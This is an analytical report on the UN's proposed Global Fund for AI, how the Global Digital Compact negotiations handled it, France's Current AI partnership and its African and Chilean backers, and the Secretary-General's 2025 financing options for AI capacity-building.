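# The UN's Proposed Global Fund for AI Commons and the Governments of the Global South

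## The 2024 UN proposal for a global fund and the Global Digital Compact's response

The Global Fund for AI is a financing scheme that advisers to the UN Secretary-General proposed in September 2024. It would gather money, computing time, data and expertise from governments, companies and foundations, and pass them to developers, researchers and officials in countries that otherwise could not get them. Some of the spending would go to AI commons, meaning data sets, models, software and testing tools that many parties may use and help maintain under shared rules. The UN's member states considered the idea while negotiating the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that they adopted that month. They asked the Secretary-General to propose ways of raising money but did not create the fund.

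The advisers were the High-level Advisory Body on AI. According to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, the Secretary-General convened it for twelve months from October 2023 and chose its 39 members, who came from 33 countries, from more than 2,000 nominations. They served in a personal capacity. Their final report, the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), is a majority consensus, meaning that the members declared broad agreement but did not have to endorse every point. The group's recommendations were not binding on states and came with no funding.

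To show how many countries are excluded from AI governance, the Advisory Body sampled seven initiatives from outside the UN, including the 2019 AI principles of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley and Seoul. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States were party to all seven, while 118 countries were party to none. Those 118 included 48 of Africa's 54 countries and none of the 29 in the UN's Western group. The sample probably overstates the exclusion, because one of the seven is a statement by ministers of the G7, which most countries cannot join, and because the Advisory Body left out the UN's own instruments, such as two General Assembly resolutions on AI from 2024.

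The Advisory Body also found that none of the world's top 100 high-performance computing clusters was in a developing country, and that only one African country had a cluster in the top 300. Its members called this a proxy, because most clusters on such lists lack the graphics processors that advanced AI needs. The count roughly measures who owned large computers in 2024, but it is a less reliable measure of who could train an AI model.

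### What the fund would pay for

Recommendation 5 of the report is to create the fund, with the stated aim to "put a floor under the AI divide". Read literally, this is a modest aim, since it means a minimum for everybody with no promise of catching up. The floor consists of what the UN calls AI enablers, the things a country needs to use AI: skills, data, models and compute (the processing power that trains and runs AI systems). The Advisory Body named five kinds of support.

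- **Shared computing resources** for training and fine-tuning models. Fine-tuning means taking an existing model and training it further on a smaller, specialised body of data. The users would be developers from countries that lack adequate capacity and cannot afford to buy it.
- **Sandboxes, benchmarks and testing tools.** A sandbox is a controlled setting where developers can try a system out before the public uses it, and a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring it.
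- **Governance, safety and interoperability solutions** "with global applicability". This is the vaguest entry. The nearest the members came to an example was a "governance stack" for security and safety testing, which would spare small users the work of validating everything themselves.
- **Data sets**, along with research into how to combine data and models for projects that serve the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's 17 development targets for 2030.
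- **A repository** of AI models and curated data sets for the same goals.

The report also outlines some first investments. A "relatively modest fund", for which the Advisory Body gave no figure, could build a minimum of shared computing capacity for small and medium-sized models. Developers could use it to fine-tune existing open-source models on their local data, taking turns on the machines and paying a reasonable fee towards upkeep. The fund could also pay people to curate high-quality data sets where no company has a commercial reason to do so, and support research, for instance on linking different computers and models.

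The members said little about governance. The board would include people from governments, companies, philanthropy, civil society and UN agencies, with scientific advice that might come from a new international panel on AI. The fund would accept in-kind contributions (computing time, training, data or expertise given instead of cash). Independent oversight would matter a good deal, because nobody can audit a donated data set the way they audit a bank transfer. The fund would also monitor the impact of its own spending. The members listed several very different bodies as possible operating models: CERN, the European physics laboratory; Gavi, which finances vaccines; the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria; a fund that pools data for crisis response; and commercial platforms that rent out computing by the hour. They did not choose between these models or say how the board would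 vote or which countries would qualify. They left a proposed AI office in the UN Secretariat to define the fund's structure, consult on it, and aim to finance initial projects within six months of being set up.

Much of the money would go through another new structure, the capacity development network proposed in Recommendation 4. This would be a chain of national and regional AI centres affiliated with the UN, ideally with one or two in each region. The centres would offer trainers, computing time and training data to researchers and social entrepreneurs, teach public officials how to govern AI, and run online courses and fellowships. The fund would collect contributions and pass them to the centres, which would deal with users. A research team short of computing power would apply to a centre in its own region, which might host a cluster or obtain time on another centre's machines with the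 help of the AI office. The members wanted the network to stimulate national capabilities rather than concentrate hardware, talent and data in a few places. They cited the Swiss-launched International Computation and AI Network as a possible starting point.

### Which parts are commons

The United Nations report uses the word "commons" mainly in connection with data. It describes "collaborative data and AI commons" as arrangements in which shared models train on pooled data, and gives the health effects of climate change as its example. Health ministries hold disease records, while meteorological services hold weather records. If many countries pooled both in a way that protected patients' privacy, researchers might find patterns that no single collection could show. Every contributor can draw on the pool.

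Capacity-building is different from creating a commons, though the two often come together. It means helping a country gain the skills, equipment, data and institutions to use and govern AI for itself. A training course for officials in one ministry builds capacity but produces nothing that others can reuse. A public archive of translated crop data is a commons even if half the countries that could use it have nobody trained to do so.

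By that test, the fund's five kinds of support do not all belong together. Many people can use the same data set, benchmark, written safety protocol or model in a public repository without leaving less for others. But an hour of processor time given to a team in Lusaka is an hour that a team in Dakar does not get, so "shared" compute is a subsidy for whichever users the fund or its centres select. Sandboxes fall in between, because anyone can copy the test software but places on a hosted system are limited.

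Even the reusable items become commons only if their terms let recipients alter and share them. The Advisory Body wanted the shared resources to include open models, but it attached no licence conditions to the repository. It also expected companies to contribute models and curated data sets at "lower-than-market cost". A discount on a proprietary model is a subsidy that may be useful, but recipients can neither alter the model nor pass it on.

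The report includes an August 2024 survey for the Advisory Body that asked experts to rate, from 1 to 5, what makes it harder for poorer countries to benefit from AI. About 70 answered this part. Weak infrastructure scored 4.46 and lack of compute 4.44, with problems training and keeping skilled people just below. Lack of access to existing models scored 3.93. The sample of opinion is small and all of these scores are high, but they suggest that a library of free models would address one of the lesser obstacles, and that expensive resources that run out with use, such as compute, would address the greater ones.

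### A farming model, from computing time to release

One of the report's examples is a model for training farmers in their local language. Suppose a university group in Malawi wants to build one that answers questions about maize and groundnuts in Chichewa. The group's steps would follow the Advisory Body's list.

The group would download a small open-source model rather than train one from scratch. The Advisory Body knew of a company in the Global South that had spent $70 million on a single three-month training run for a large language model, and a fund of modest size could not pay for many of those. To fine-tune the model, the group would apply to its regional centre for a limited number of hours on a shared cluster and pay a usage fee.

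Data would be harder to obtain. Useful advice depends on how climate, soil and farming practice interact, and the Advisory Body singled out agriculture as a field short of both data and the means of collecting it. Somebody would have to record what agricultural advisers tell farmers, transcribe it in Chichewa, check it, and match it to local soils and seasons. No company is likely to pay for this, and the Advisory Body proposed financing curated data sets for such situations. Farmers might reasonably want a say in how others use their records. For such cases, the Advisory Body suggested data trusts, in which trustees control access on terms the data's owners have set.

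The model would then need testing, because one that gives the wrong pesticide dose in fluent Chichewa is worse than no model. In a sandbox, agronomists could ask it several hundred typical questions, which would be worth keeping as a set, and score the answers. The group could fix the worst failures before any farmer relied on the model.

Whether the fund has built a commons depends on what the group releases. If the group puts the model, the data and the test questions into the repository under an open licence, a team in Zambia, where people speak closely related forms of the language, can adapt all three and send back corrections. If the group publishes only a phone app, the fund has still raised Malawi's capacity, but the Zambian team has to start from the beginning.

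The example also shows a gap in Recommendation 5, which mentions compute for training and fine-tuning but not the compute needed to answer thousands of farmers every day for as long as the service lasts. The service would also need electricity and internet connections, which the members called a prerequisite and left to other investors.

### The case for the fund

The Advisory Body gave several reasons why rich countries and companies should pay. One was fairness, and another was that wider access to development and testing facilities would help address the concentration of power in a handful of technology companies. The members also hoped that working together on AI would build habits of cooperation that ease geopolitical rivalry, and that governments with different regulations would have a reason to agree on common templates for handling data and models. They compared AI with climate change,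 where the costs of action fall unevenly and poorer countries need assistance to join the common effort.

I would not give these arguments equal weight, and neither need the reader.

The fairness argument holds without a forecast. The climate comparison is weaker than it looks, because a donor that pays a poor country to cut emissions is acting partly in its own interest, since its own climate benefits too. It gains much less from an AI farming model in Malawi. The members replied that advanced economies would get a broader digital economy and better flows of talent and data in return, which is plausible but hard to measure. Small models on time-shared machines would hardly reduce the concentration of power in the largest companies, and the fund could bring those companies new customers if they supply it with discounted computing and models.

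The members wrote that they approached the recommendation "with humility" because powerful market forces shape who gets talent and compute, and geopolitical competition works against scientific collaboration. They did not promise compute that even the wealthiest countries and companies struggle to acquire, and they doubted that more compute was always the answer. They had also noticed little interest among member states in an expensive new organisation.

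### From a fund to "financing options"

Diplomats had been discussing the fund for months before the Advisory Body published its final report. Sweden and Zambia, the co-facilitators of the Compact negotiations according to Digital Watch's *Revised version of Global Digital Compact draft made available*, included a fund in the zero draft of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024). It had a target of $100 million and would have paid for data sets, skills training, and compute to apply existing models to local data. The first and second revisions of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024) kept the fund, but the second omitted the target. The third revision, the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3 silence procedure* (2024), omitted the fund as well. (Under a silence procedure, a text passes unless a government objects before a deadline.) The final wording, in the United Nations'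 *Objective 5.9*, mentions the fund again but does not include a decision to create it.

| Text, 2024 | What the Secretary-General was to do | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 1 April | Establish a Global Fund for AI and Emerging Technologies for Sustainable Development | $100 million target at launch in 2025 |
| First revision, 15 May | Establish the same fund | $100 million initially, at launch in 2025 |
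| Second revision, 26 June | Establish a Global Fund for AI for Sustainable Development and report on progress within 12 months | None |
| Third revision, 11 July | Develop "innovative financing options" | None |
| Adopted Compact, September | Develop "innovative voluntary financing options" that take the Advisory Body's fund proposal into account | None |

Negotiators had already removed a fund from a draft of the Compact when the Advisory Body recommended one in September. The adopted request shares almost none of Recommendation 5's operative wording. It concerns financing for AI capacity-building in general, with the fund as one input. The options must complement the UN's existing funding mechanisms, and governments stressed investment from the private sector and philanthropy. The General Assembly would then consider the options, but it is not committed to anything further. The United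 Nations' *Global Digital Compact* page lists a commitment to "consider options for a Global Fund on AI", which gives the fund slightly more prominence than the request does. No government pledged money in this clause, and none would have had to under the zero draft, since the $100 million was to come from voluntary contributions.

The drafts do not show who asked for the deletion. The best public evidence of what governments wanted is a session on 5 April 2024. Digital Watch's *(3rd meeting) Global Digital Compact* (2024) provides a machine-made transcript of it, so the wording may not be exact. Uganda spoke for the G77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN. The group wanted stronger language on capacity-building and technology transfer throughout the text, and objected to wording that made such transfers voluntary. It called the AI proposals a good basis, but said that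 any new body should fill a real gap or reinforce existing arrangements, given the budgetary implications and the UN's shortage of cash. Richer countries were asking for a similar condition.

The United States wanted to strengthen existing institutions and avoid duplicating them, and pointed to the work of UN agencies and the investments of the multilateral development banks. It also asked for safeguards for intellectual property, which affect how freely anyone could share models and data. The European Union said it did not support new entities that duplicate or erode existing ones, and asked what the proposed structures would add and what they would cost. It suggested other forums might be better equipped to support AI capacity-building. Neither the United States nor the European Union criticized the fund by name. Japan, citing the UN's liquidity crisis, wanted to match the commitments to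 existing institutions before considering new ones, and Switzerland asked for a thorough gap analysis.

Developing countries also showed little enthusiasm for the fund that day. India took note of the funding mechanism. China asked for help with capacity-building and for full use of existing mechanisms. The Democratic Republic of Congo, speaking for the French-speaking countries, proposed a separate global fund to fight digital illiteracy. ICT4Peace (2024), a foundation in Geneva, was not convinced by the fund or the other new bodies and wanted the rationale for each explained. Most of the recorded objections were about institutions and cost, and hardly anyone disputed that poorer countries needed the help.

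Shared resources fared better than the fund. The co-facilitators' zero draft described digital public goods as open-source software, platforms, data, standards and content that people can freely use and adapt. By June the draft also listed AI models and included commitments to develop and maintain open AI systems by 2030 and to increase investment in digital public goods, especially in developing countries. The July draft encouraged partnerships to widen access to open AI models, open training data and compute. The April and May drafts used the term "data commons", which the June draft replaced with "open data initiatives". In July, however, negotiators added that all stakeholders, including communities and individuals, would create and manage these initiatives, which is close to a commons. These passages set no budget and make no body responsible for funding the models and data they promote.

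The Secretary-General submitted his financing options in 2025. The G77 and China, the developing countries' bloc, kept calling for the fund and complained in April 2026 that it was missing from the plan for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

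## Current AI since 2025, and what backing from Kenya, Nigeria, Morocco and Chile means

Five months after governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, France launched Current AI, a separate partnership that would pay for some of the same things as the UN fund. Current AI is a non-profit that makes grants for AI data sets, open-source tools and auditing, and has begun to build its own products. Its founders presented it on 11 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris, which France and India co-chaired. They announced $400 million in funding and hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years.

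Kenya, Nigeria, Morocco and Chile have all backed Current AI, so far mostly by endorsing it. Morocco later promised money but did not publish an amount. There is no public record that any of the four governments has paid Current AI.

### The launch and its argument about data

Current AI's founders divided its work into three parts in the launch release, MacArthur Foundation's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025). Under data, Current AI would widen access to locally relevant data sets in fields such as health, education and media. Under openness, it would promote standards and tools that let people adapt AI for themselves. Accountability covered auditing, transparency and public engagement.

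Current AI's founder, Martin Tisné, believed that the bottleneck for public goods in AI was data, not computing power. Kahn (2025) reported in *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* that Tisné argued much of the data people need, for instance to study cancer, is not on the internet. Governments often hold this data, but the public cannot easily get it. Governments could also create data sets that companies cannot. Tisné also wanted small models for particular uses, because they tend to need less energy and are easier to check for bias.

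The four governments took the same view when they and six others endorsed *The Paris Charter on Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (2025). They agreed that the main bottleneck was good data with proper rules for its use, although they accepted that the market for compute was too concentrated. The experts in the Advisory Body's survey had given more weight to compute. Both views could be right, since a team with no machines needs compute first, while a team adapting a small model to a language with little written material will probably run short of data first. But the two views lead to different budgets. Data sets generally cost less than computing clusters, so an organisation with a few hundred million dollars has practical reasons to side with Tisné.

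### What the governments signed

All four countries are listed on three texts from the summit. The broadest is the summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published in English. Fifty-eight countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission signed it. They noted that "founding members" had launched a platform for public-interest AI to support digital public goods, technical assistance and capacity-building. Signing did not commit anyone to fund the platform.

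The Paris Charter, which has only ten signatories, comes closer to a commitment. Its signatories supported creating a global initiative and agreed to identify their contributions to it by 30 June 2025. The text contains no sums, and a contribution could have been data or expertise instead of cash.

The third text, the launch release, lists "core partners" and "country partners" separately. The core partners are the French government, Google, Salesforce, the MacArthur, McGovern and Ford foundations, and the AI Collaborative, a philanthropic body that Tisné runs within the Omidyar Network. The nine country partners are Kenya, Nigeria, Morocco, Chile, Finland, France, Germany, Slovenia and Switzerland. France is the only name on both lists, which suggests that the money came from the core partners.

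The release is inconclusive because it also attributes part of the $400 million to unnamed "other leading governments." *11 tech bosses back launch of 'public interest' AI partnership* (2025), an AFP report from just before the launch, cited Current AI as saying the money would come from governments including France, Germany, Finland, Chile and Nigeria, as well as from companies and philanthropies. Kahn, writing the same day, described the eight countries other than France only as supporting the initiative. AFP may have been correct about what Current AI expected, but there is no published figure for a contribution from either Chile or Nigeria.

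Sources disagree even on who the founding members were. The copy of the summit statement in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* lists nine, including India but not Switzerland, while the launch release does the reverse. PRNigeria's *AI Paris Summit* (2025) counts eight. In February 2025, "founding member" seems to have been more of a courtesy than a legal status.

### Morocco, Kenya, Nigeria and Chile

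**Morocco** has gone furthest. On 2 July 2025, two days after the charter's deadline, it announced a memorandum of understanding with Current AI at a national AI conference. According to Yabiladi's *Current AI and Morocco partner to promote public-interest AI in Africa*, the government committed money to pilot projects on linguistic diversity, healthcare and accountability. iAfrica also reported government funding. Neither report gave an amount or a payment date, so they show only that Morocco has promised money.

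Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni, the minister for digital transition, explained her support at the summit by telling the state news agency that Current AI would develop tailored, trustworthy AI and ease concerns about the technology, as MAP's *Morocco Joins AI Action Summit, Backs $400 Million Initiative* (2025) reported. In July she focused more on Africa, saying she wanted it to speak with one voice on AI and depend less on foreign technology. Her national policy also emphasizes sovereignty. Under AI Made in Morocco, which iAfrica covered at its launch in 2026, the government aims to add 100 billion dirhams (about $10 billion) to the economy by 2030, create 50,000 AI-related jobs and train 200,000 graduates. Morocco has worked with the UN as well as Current AI. In September 2025 it launched a digital development hub for Africa and the Arab states with the UN Development Programme, as UNDP (2025)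 announced.

**Kenya** was one of several African countries involved in the working groups and steering committees that prepared the Paris summit, according to TechTrendsKE's *CS Kabogo, Amb. Thigo Lead Kenyan Delegation as France AI Summit Begins*. Mwananchi's opinion article *Kenya must take lead in shaping the future of AI* presented the endorsement as a commitment to equitable and inclusive AI. It also linked Kenya's leadership in technology to President William Ruto's Bottom-Up Economic Transformation Agenda, which relies on the digital economy.

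Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, also sat on the UN Advisory Body. He wants the country to move from being "merely a user to a creator of technology", as he put it in The Standard's *Kenya joins global elite shaping artificial intelligence rules*. Lusige (2026) reported in *Kenya courts global AI firms in push to accelerate digital transformation* that the government was also seeking closer partnerships with leading AI companies after Thigo met the leadership of Anthropic. Kenya has published no pledge to Current AI, and the only money on record between them is a grant from Current AI to an organisation in Kenya.

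While in Paris, **Nigeria's** president, Bola Tinubu, and its digital economy minister, Bosun Tijani, also met Google's chief executive to discuss using AI for economic growth. *#WeekInReview* (2025), from Nigeria's Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy, lists the meeting as a key highlight. Tijani had convened more than 120 researchers, startups and public-sector leaders in April 2024 to work on a national AI strategy, according to Techpoint Africa. The cabinet has since approved a National AI Trust to raise resources and steer investment, and iAfrica reported that the MacArthur Foundation helped to organise a meeting in London on its design. Nigeria therefore deals directly with two of Current AI's core partners, Google and MacArthur, on its own national plans. Those relationships may matter more to it than being listed as a country partner.

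**Chile** already had a partnership with France when it came to the summit. Its science minister, Aisén Etcheverry, was due to open a side event on a Franco-Chilean AI centre with the head of Inria, France's national computer science institute. The organisers presented the alliance as a way to advance public-interest AI and close technological gaps, according to ENS-PSL's *Franco-Chilean Center on AI*. Supporting a French initiative with the same aims would have required little from Chile. Apart from AFP's sentence, there is no sign that Chile or Current AI gave the other money.

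### From $400 million to $3.2 million

Current AI made its first grants in June 2026, sixteen months after its launch. They totalled $3.2 million and went to four organisations, according to The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind*.

| Stage | Amount | What is known about it |
|---|---|---|
| Fundraising goal | $2.5 billion over five years | A target, most of it not yet committed |
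| Total commitments | More than $400 million | No public breakdown by donor |
| France's share | €100 million | The Next Web called it seed money but gave no payment dates |
| Morocco's share | Unpublished | A commitment to support pilot projects |
| Shares of Kenya, Nigeria and Chile | None published | AFP named Chile and Nigeria as expected sources |
| First grants | $3.2 million | Four organisations, June 2026 |

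The first grants come to 0.8% of the commitments. Total spending must be higher, because Current AI also pays staff and builds products, and a new organisation with five years of plans would not hand out everything at once. Still, developers have probably received far less than the $400 million associated with the partnership.

The headline figure has also barely changed. Current AI (2025) cited backing of "over $400 million" in July 2025, when it advertised for its first chief executive, and The Next Web gave nearly the same total a year later. *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot*, from EPFL, the Swiss technology institute in Lausanne, described Current AI as "mobilizing $2.5 billion". This larger figure needs even more care, because a reader could easily take it for money in hand.

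### What the money has produced

The four grantees work in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon. The Kenyan grantee, Masakhane, develops technology for African languages. The funded projects include data sets for more than 50 African languages, offline tools that keep Indigenous communities' data inside their own territory, and tools for auditing AI systems. Of the three countries, only Kenya is a country partner, and Lebanon signed neither the charter nor the summit statement. Organisations can evidently get a grant even if their government has not backed Current AI.

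India was not on the launch release's list, but one of the first products is for Indian users. Current AI worked with Bhashini, the Indian government's language technology programme, on Suno Sutra, a pocket-sized device with an open-source design that runs AI in 22 Indian languages without an internet connection. This partly avoids the running costs that the UN's Recommendation 5 left out. The model runs on the device, so there is no server to pay for, but somebody still has to buy the devices and keep them charged.

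Alpha Chat, a chatbot that Current AI launched in Geneva in July 2026, is more experimental. Ten organisations, including Hugging Face, Mozilla and the MIT Media Lab, built it in seven weeks from parts they already had or could supply, such as safety tools and computing power. It runs on Apertus, a language model from EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Current AI chose Apertus after an independent evaluation of openly available models for their origin, openness, governance and handling of different languages. The chatbot does not present itself as a person. Users can see how much time and energy they have used and which tools the system is using, and they can delete all their data with one click.

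The chatbot is the first milestone of AI Potluck, a twelve-month project to assemble a complete AI product from open-source components. Seven weeks is quick, but Swiss public institutions had already made the most expensive component. Current AI chose the parts and got ten organisations to fit them together. It has also published a map of the open-source AI ecosystem, which Civic Tech Field Guide's *Gap Map v0.1* (2026) catalogued, and agreed with the Japanese company Sakana AI to build open systems for Japanese and for communities in the Global South that large models serve poorly.

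### Who decides, and the main objections

Tisné chairs the board, according to Groupe d'études géopolitiques, and Ayah Bdeir, who used to run AI strategy at Mozilla, is chief executive. Current AI announced an interim committee in May 2025 and planned its first general assembly for that July. Members of an association usually control it through such an assembly, and Morocco expected to formalise its role there, which is the best evidence that any of the four countries has a say. There is no public record of board seats or voting rights for Kenya, Nigeria or Chile, although the charter's signatories had said governments, civil society and affected communities would take part in the initiative's governance.

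French influence is easier to see. At the launch, Tisné was France's special envoy for public-interest AI as well as Current AI's founder and the head of one of its main funders. President Emmanuel Macron said in the launch release that the partnership would help develop "our own AI ecosystems in France and Europe", along with innovation elsewhere. Tisné's answer was that countries other than the United States and China are "more in the same boat" than they think. That is a fair description of their dependence on foreign models, but it fits their influence within Current AI less well, because France has put up €100 million and Kenya has published no contribution.

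Company money raises a different worry, because the charter's signatories wanted an alternative to market concentration and two of the core partners are Google and Salesforce. Bdeir replied that the backers are "not investors, they're funders". That addresses the suspicion that they expect a financial return, but donors can also influence an organisation through what they agree to pay for next year. Nothing on record shows Google or Salesforce doing this. A published breakdown of the commitments would show how much Current AI depends on the two companies.

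When asked whether $3.2 million could make a difference, Bdeir said that scale "is not always the measure" and called the belief that it is "the Big Tech paradigm". She has a point about language data, where a modest grant can produce something no company would bother to make. Her answer is less convincing from an organisation that wants to raise $2.5 billion and build an open alternative to commercial AI, from chips to apps.

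### Current AI beside a UN fund

Within a year and a half, Current AI had made grants and released a chatbot, while the UN fund was still a proposal. Current AI's founders did not need the agreement of 193 member states, and they started with data sets and existing open-source components, which take less time and money than a computing cluster. The Advisory Body had hoped the UN fund would move at a similar pace, but diplomats had to approve it first.

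Countries outside Current AI's founding group would probably have more influence over a UN fund than over Current AI, because a fund that the General Assembly created would answer in some way to all UN members. Ten governments endorsed Current AI's charter, and a country that did not has no obvious way to apply pressure if it dislikes the projects chosen. But members' influence over a UN fund would have limits, because the fund would also depend on voluntary contributions, and large donors could influence it by threatening to leave.

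The biggest practical difference between Current AI and the Advisory Body's plan is in compute. Shared machines were central to the plan. The Paris statement listed compute among the things the new platform would support, but Current AI has announced no general offer of computing time to developers in Kenya, Nigeria, Morocco or Chile. A Nigerian university with data but no processors would still have to find computing time elsewhere.

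Current AI has done better at producing things that others can reuse. Anyone can build on the design of Suno Sutra or the code of Alpha Chat, and EPFL and its partners released the data and training methods behind Apertus along with the model. The African language data could become a commons too, depending on the terms of release. The grantee in the Amazon is deliberately keeping data out of general circulation, but communities elsewhere may be able to copy its tools without seeing the data they protect. Bdeir has complained that developers train models on missionary Bible translations in some Indigenous languages before the communities have agreed, and she admits that none of the grantees has fully worked out who owns the data. A UN fund would face the same problem, for which the Advisory Body suggested data trusts.

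## The Secretary-General's 2025 plan for paying for the fund

In July 2025, UN Secretary-General António Guterres sent member states the financing options they had requested in the Global Digital Compact. His report, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (A/79/966, 2025), proposed a Global Fund for AI with a first commitment of $1 billion to $3 billion. That is at least ten times the target that negotiators had dropped from the Compact a year earlier. All contributions would be voluntary, and the report lists no pledges.

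The Advisory Body had left open the fund's size and most of how it would operate. Guterres specified much of both. He also changed the fund's main purpose to building AI capacity in individual countries that have almost none, with shared resources supporting that work.

### Five tiers of AI maturity

Guterres sorted countries into five tiers by their compute, data, skilled workers, national strategies, international links and digital economies.

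| Tier | What countries have | How they would move up | Likely sources of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, "AI nascent" | Unreliable power and internet, little compute or data, few experts, usually no strategy | Build a minimum capacity and open a national AI centre | Taxes, philanthropy, aid |
| 1, "AI experimenters" | Basic compute in universities or government, first pilots in health, education or farming | Expand compute and choose priority sectors | Taxes, philanthropy, aid |
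| 2, "AI ready" | National data centres or mid-sized clusters, some start-ups | Scale up compute and data, finance new companies | Philanthropy, development banks and private partners together |
| 3, "AI-enabled" | Stable power, advanced cloud services, AI in wide use | Learn to train large models | The same mix, with more private money |
| 4, "AI developers" | Their own large models and frontier research | Already at the top | Private shares and loans |

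Guterres described the tiers but set no scores or cut-offs, and he did not assign any country to a tier. He expected tiers 0 and 1 to be mostly least developed countries (the UN's category for the poorest states), landlocked developing countries and small island states. Someone would have to set a cut-off before the fund could pay anyone, and a government close to it would have a reason to look less prepared than it is.

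Private investors mostly stay away from tiers 0 and 1 because they cannot expect to earn enough to justify the risk. A data centre that loses power several times a week and has few paying customers will probably lose money, even if it is useful to the local university. Grants do not need to earn a return. Guterres therefore recommended that countries in these tiers start with a little computing equipment of their own, add rented cloud capacity, and pay for both out of taxes, philanthropy or aid. Lending becomes realistic once a country has users and revenue, and the fund would try to get countries to that point.

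The floor that he wanted under every country has the awkward name of minimum irreducible AI capacity. It consists of enough skills, compute, data and models to begin experimenting safely, together with a national strategy and links to other countries. Guterres counted electricity and a stable internet connection as part of basic compute infrastructure, whereas the Advisory Body had left them to other investors. (The vocabulary also shifts. In the 2025 report, "enablers" are strategies and cooperation, while skills, compute, data and models are "foundations".)

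With that minimum in place, a health ministry could pilot a diagnostic tool, regulators could learn enough to write rules, and graduates would have somewhere to work in their own country. Guterres also argued that countries need some technical knowledge of their own before they can negotiate seriously about AI standards. He expected the minimum to be about the same size everywhere at first, but he did not say what it would cost, so it is unclear whether $1 billion would be enough for ten countries or fifty.

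### How large the gap is

In 2024, 59 per cent of UN member states and 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy. Guterres took both figures from an index that Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence maintains. The figures are better evidence that countries lack plans than that they lack money, because a strategy costs little to write. Guterres acknowledged that many countries with a strategy lack a clear plan for carrying it out.

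He also looked at who might miss out on the large sums that governments and others had recently announced. Early in 2025, the Global AI Summit on Africa resolved to set up a $60 billion fund, and the European Union launched €200 billion of investment. In several cases nobody had said where the money would come from. The UN classes 92 states as vulnerable because they are least developed, landlocked or small islands. Even if the African fund reached all 54 countries on the continent, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere, including ten least developed countries, might get nothing from the recent announcements.

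The 48 states "would still not necessarily be covered", which is a weaker claim than saying they have no support. Development banks were already paying for some AI projects.

### How the fund would work

The fund would pool contributions, so that a country could apply to one body instead of dealing with a dozen donors. Governments and philanthropies would provide the core funding, and development banks and companies could add money or expertise. An administrative agent, which Guterres did not name, would run the fund. A steering committee that included donors, UN bodies and representatives of recipients would guide its decisions.

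If Malawi qualified at tier 0 and wanted a national AI centre with a small cluster, its officials would submit a proposal with goals, activities and a budget. Independent technical panels would assess it, and small donors and civil society could comment through an advisory group. If the steering committee approved the proposal, the agent would start paying. Under payment by results, later instalments would depend on milestones, such as training an agreed number of people. The fund would disclose its contributions and decisions and report every year on what had changed in the countries it supported. Guterres allowed two to four years for a first group of countries to move from tier 0 to tier 1, and suggested the fund could close once it had met its goals.

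Guterres recommended ordinary grants for tier 0 because they are predictable, and payment by results because it rewards achievement. These aims can conflict, since a ministry with two AI specialists might miss a milestone because its processors arrive late, and then lose the money it needed to catch up. He did not explain when each kind of grant would apply. The financial reports would give only the fund's overall spending, so outsiders might know which projects the committee had approved but not what each had spent.

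Split evenly among the 92 vulnerable states, $1 billion comes to about $11 million each and $3 billion to about $33 million. This is only an illustration, because eligibility would depend on a country's tier, but Guterres expects countries to need similar amounts, which makes an even split more plausible. Over four years, $11 million is under $3 million a year, which might pay for a modest cluster, some training and the staff of a small centre. Even $33 million is less than half the cost of the $70 million training run that the Advisory Body cited.

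Much of the money for AI capacity-building would still bypass the fund, so Guterres also proposed a coordination platform for other funders. They could use it to agree on common goals, compare their investment plans every quarter, find projects ready for support, and measure results the same way. Countries at every tier could benefit. The platform would not finance anything itself, and it could not force funders to coordinate because each would keep control of its own money.

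A matching service would handle in-kind contributions. A country might ask for processor time, a training course or data in a local language, and the service would look for a company, university or government willing to provide it. Companies would charge no more than cost and get access to new markets and talent in return. As an example of in-kind help, Guterres cited a course for officials run by GIZ, Germany's development agency, and wrote that over 87 per cent of its graduates had implemented national AI strategies within 18 months. That figure is hard to take literally, because governments adopt national strategies, and thirty graduates from one country would normally have one strategy between them.

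### Five ways to raise the money

**A share of technology transactions** is the most original proposal. Large platforms would form a consortium and give the fund between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of "relevant technology transactions". That is one to five cents on a $100 purchase, so the totals depend on an enormous volume of transactions.

| Share given | Transactions needed to raise $1 billion | Transactions needed to raise $3 billion |
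|---|---|---|
| 0.05 per cent | $2 trillion | $6 trillion |
| 0.01 per cent | $10 trillion | $30 trillion |

The platforms could take several years to reach these totals. A company that handled $500 billion of transactions a year would contribute $50 million to $250 million annually, so even at the higher rate the fund would need four such companies to raise $1 billion a year. Guterres did not define a relevant transaction. Trillions of dollars in transactions are conceivable if the term covers everything customers buy through a platform, but the same percentage would raise far less if it covers only the fees the platform keeps.

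**Digital-asset contributions** would come from cryptocurrency exchanges and blockchain services, again as a small share of transactions. Guterres suggested no percentage. He considered these contributions appropriate because blockchains use a lot of computing power and have links to AI infrastructure, but this does little to explain why an exchange would want to pay. He wanted the contributions to meet established safeguards on financial management.

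**Co-financing with development banks** would combine the fund's grants with the banks' loans. A $10 million grant might persuade a bank to lend $20 million for a data centre. The project's budget would then be three times what the grant alone would provide, but the country would have to repay the $20 million.

**AI development bonds** would let the fund spend future donations early. If donors bound themselves to pay $100 million a year for ten years, a treasury manager such as the World Bank could sell bonds against those promises. The fund could spend most of the $1 billion almost at once, and the rest would cover interest and fees. The donors' payments would go to the bondholders as they came in. Donors would still have to provide the money, and a pledge that one government made voluntarily would bind its successors.

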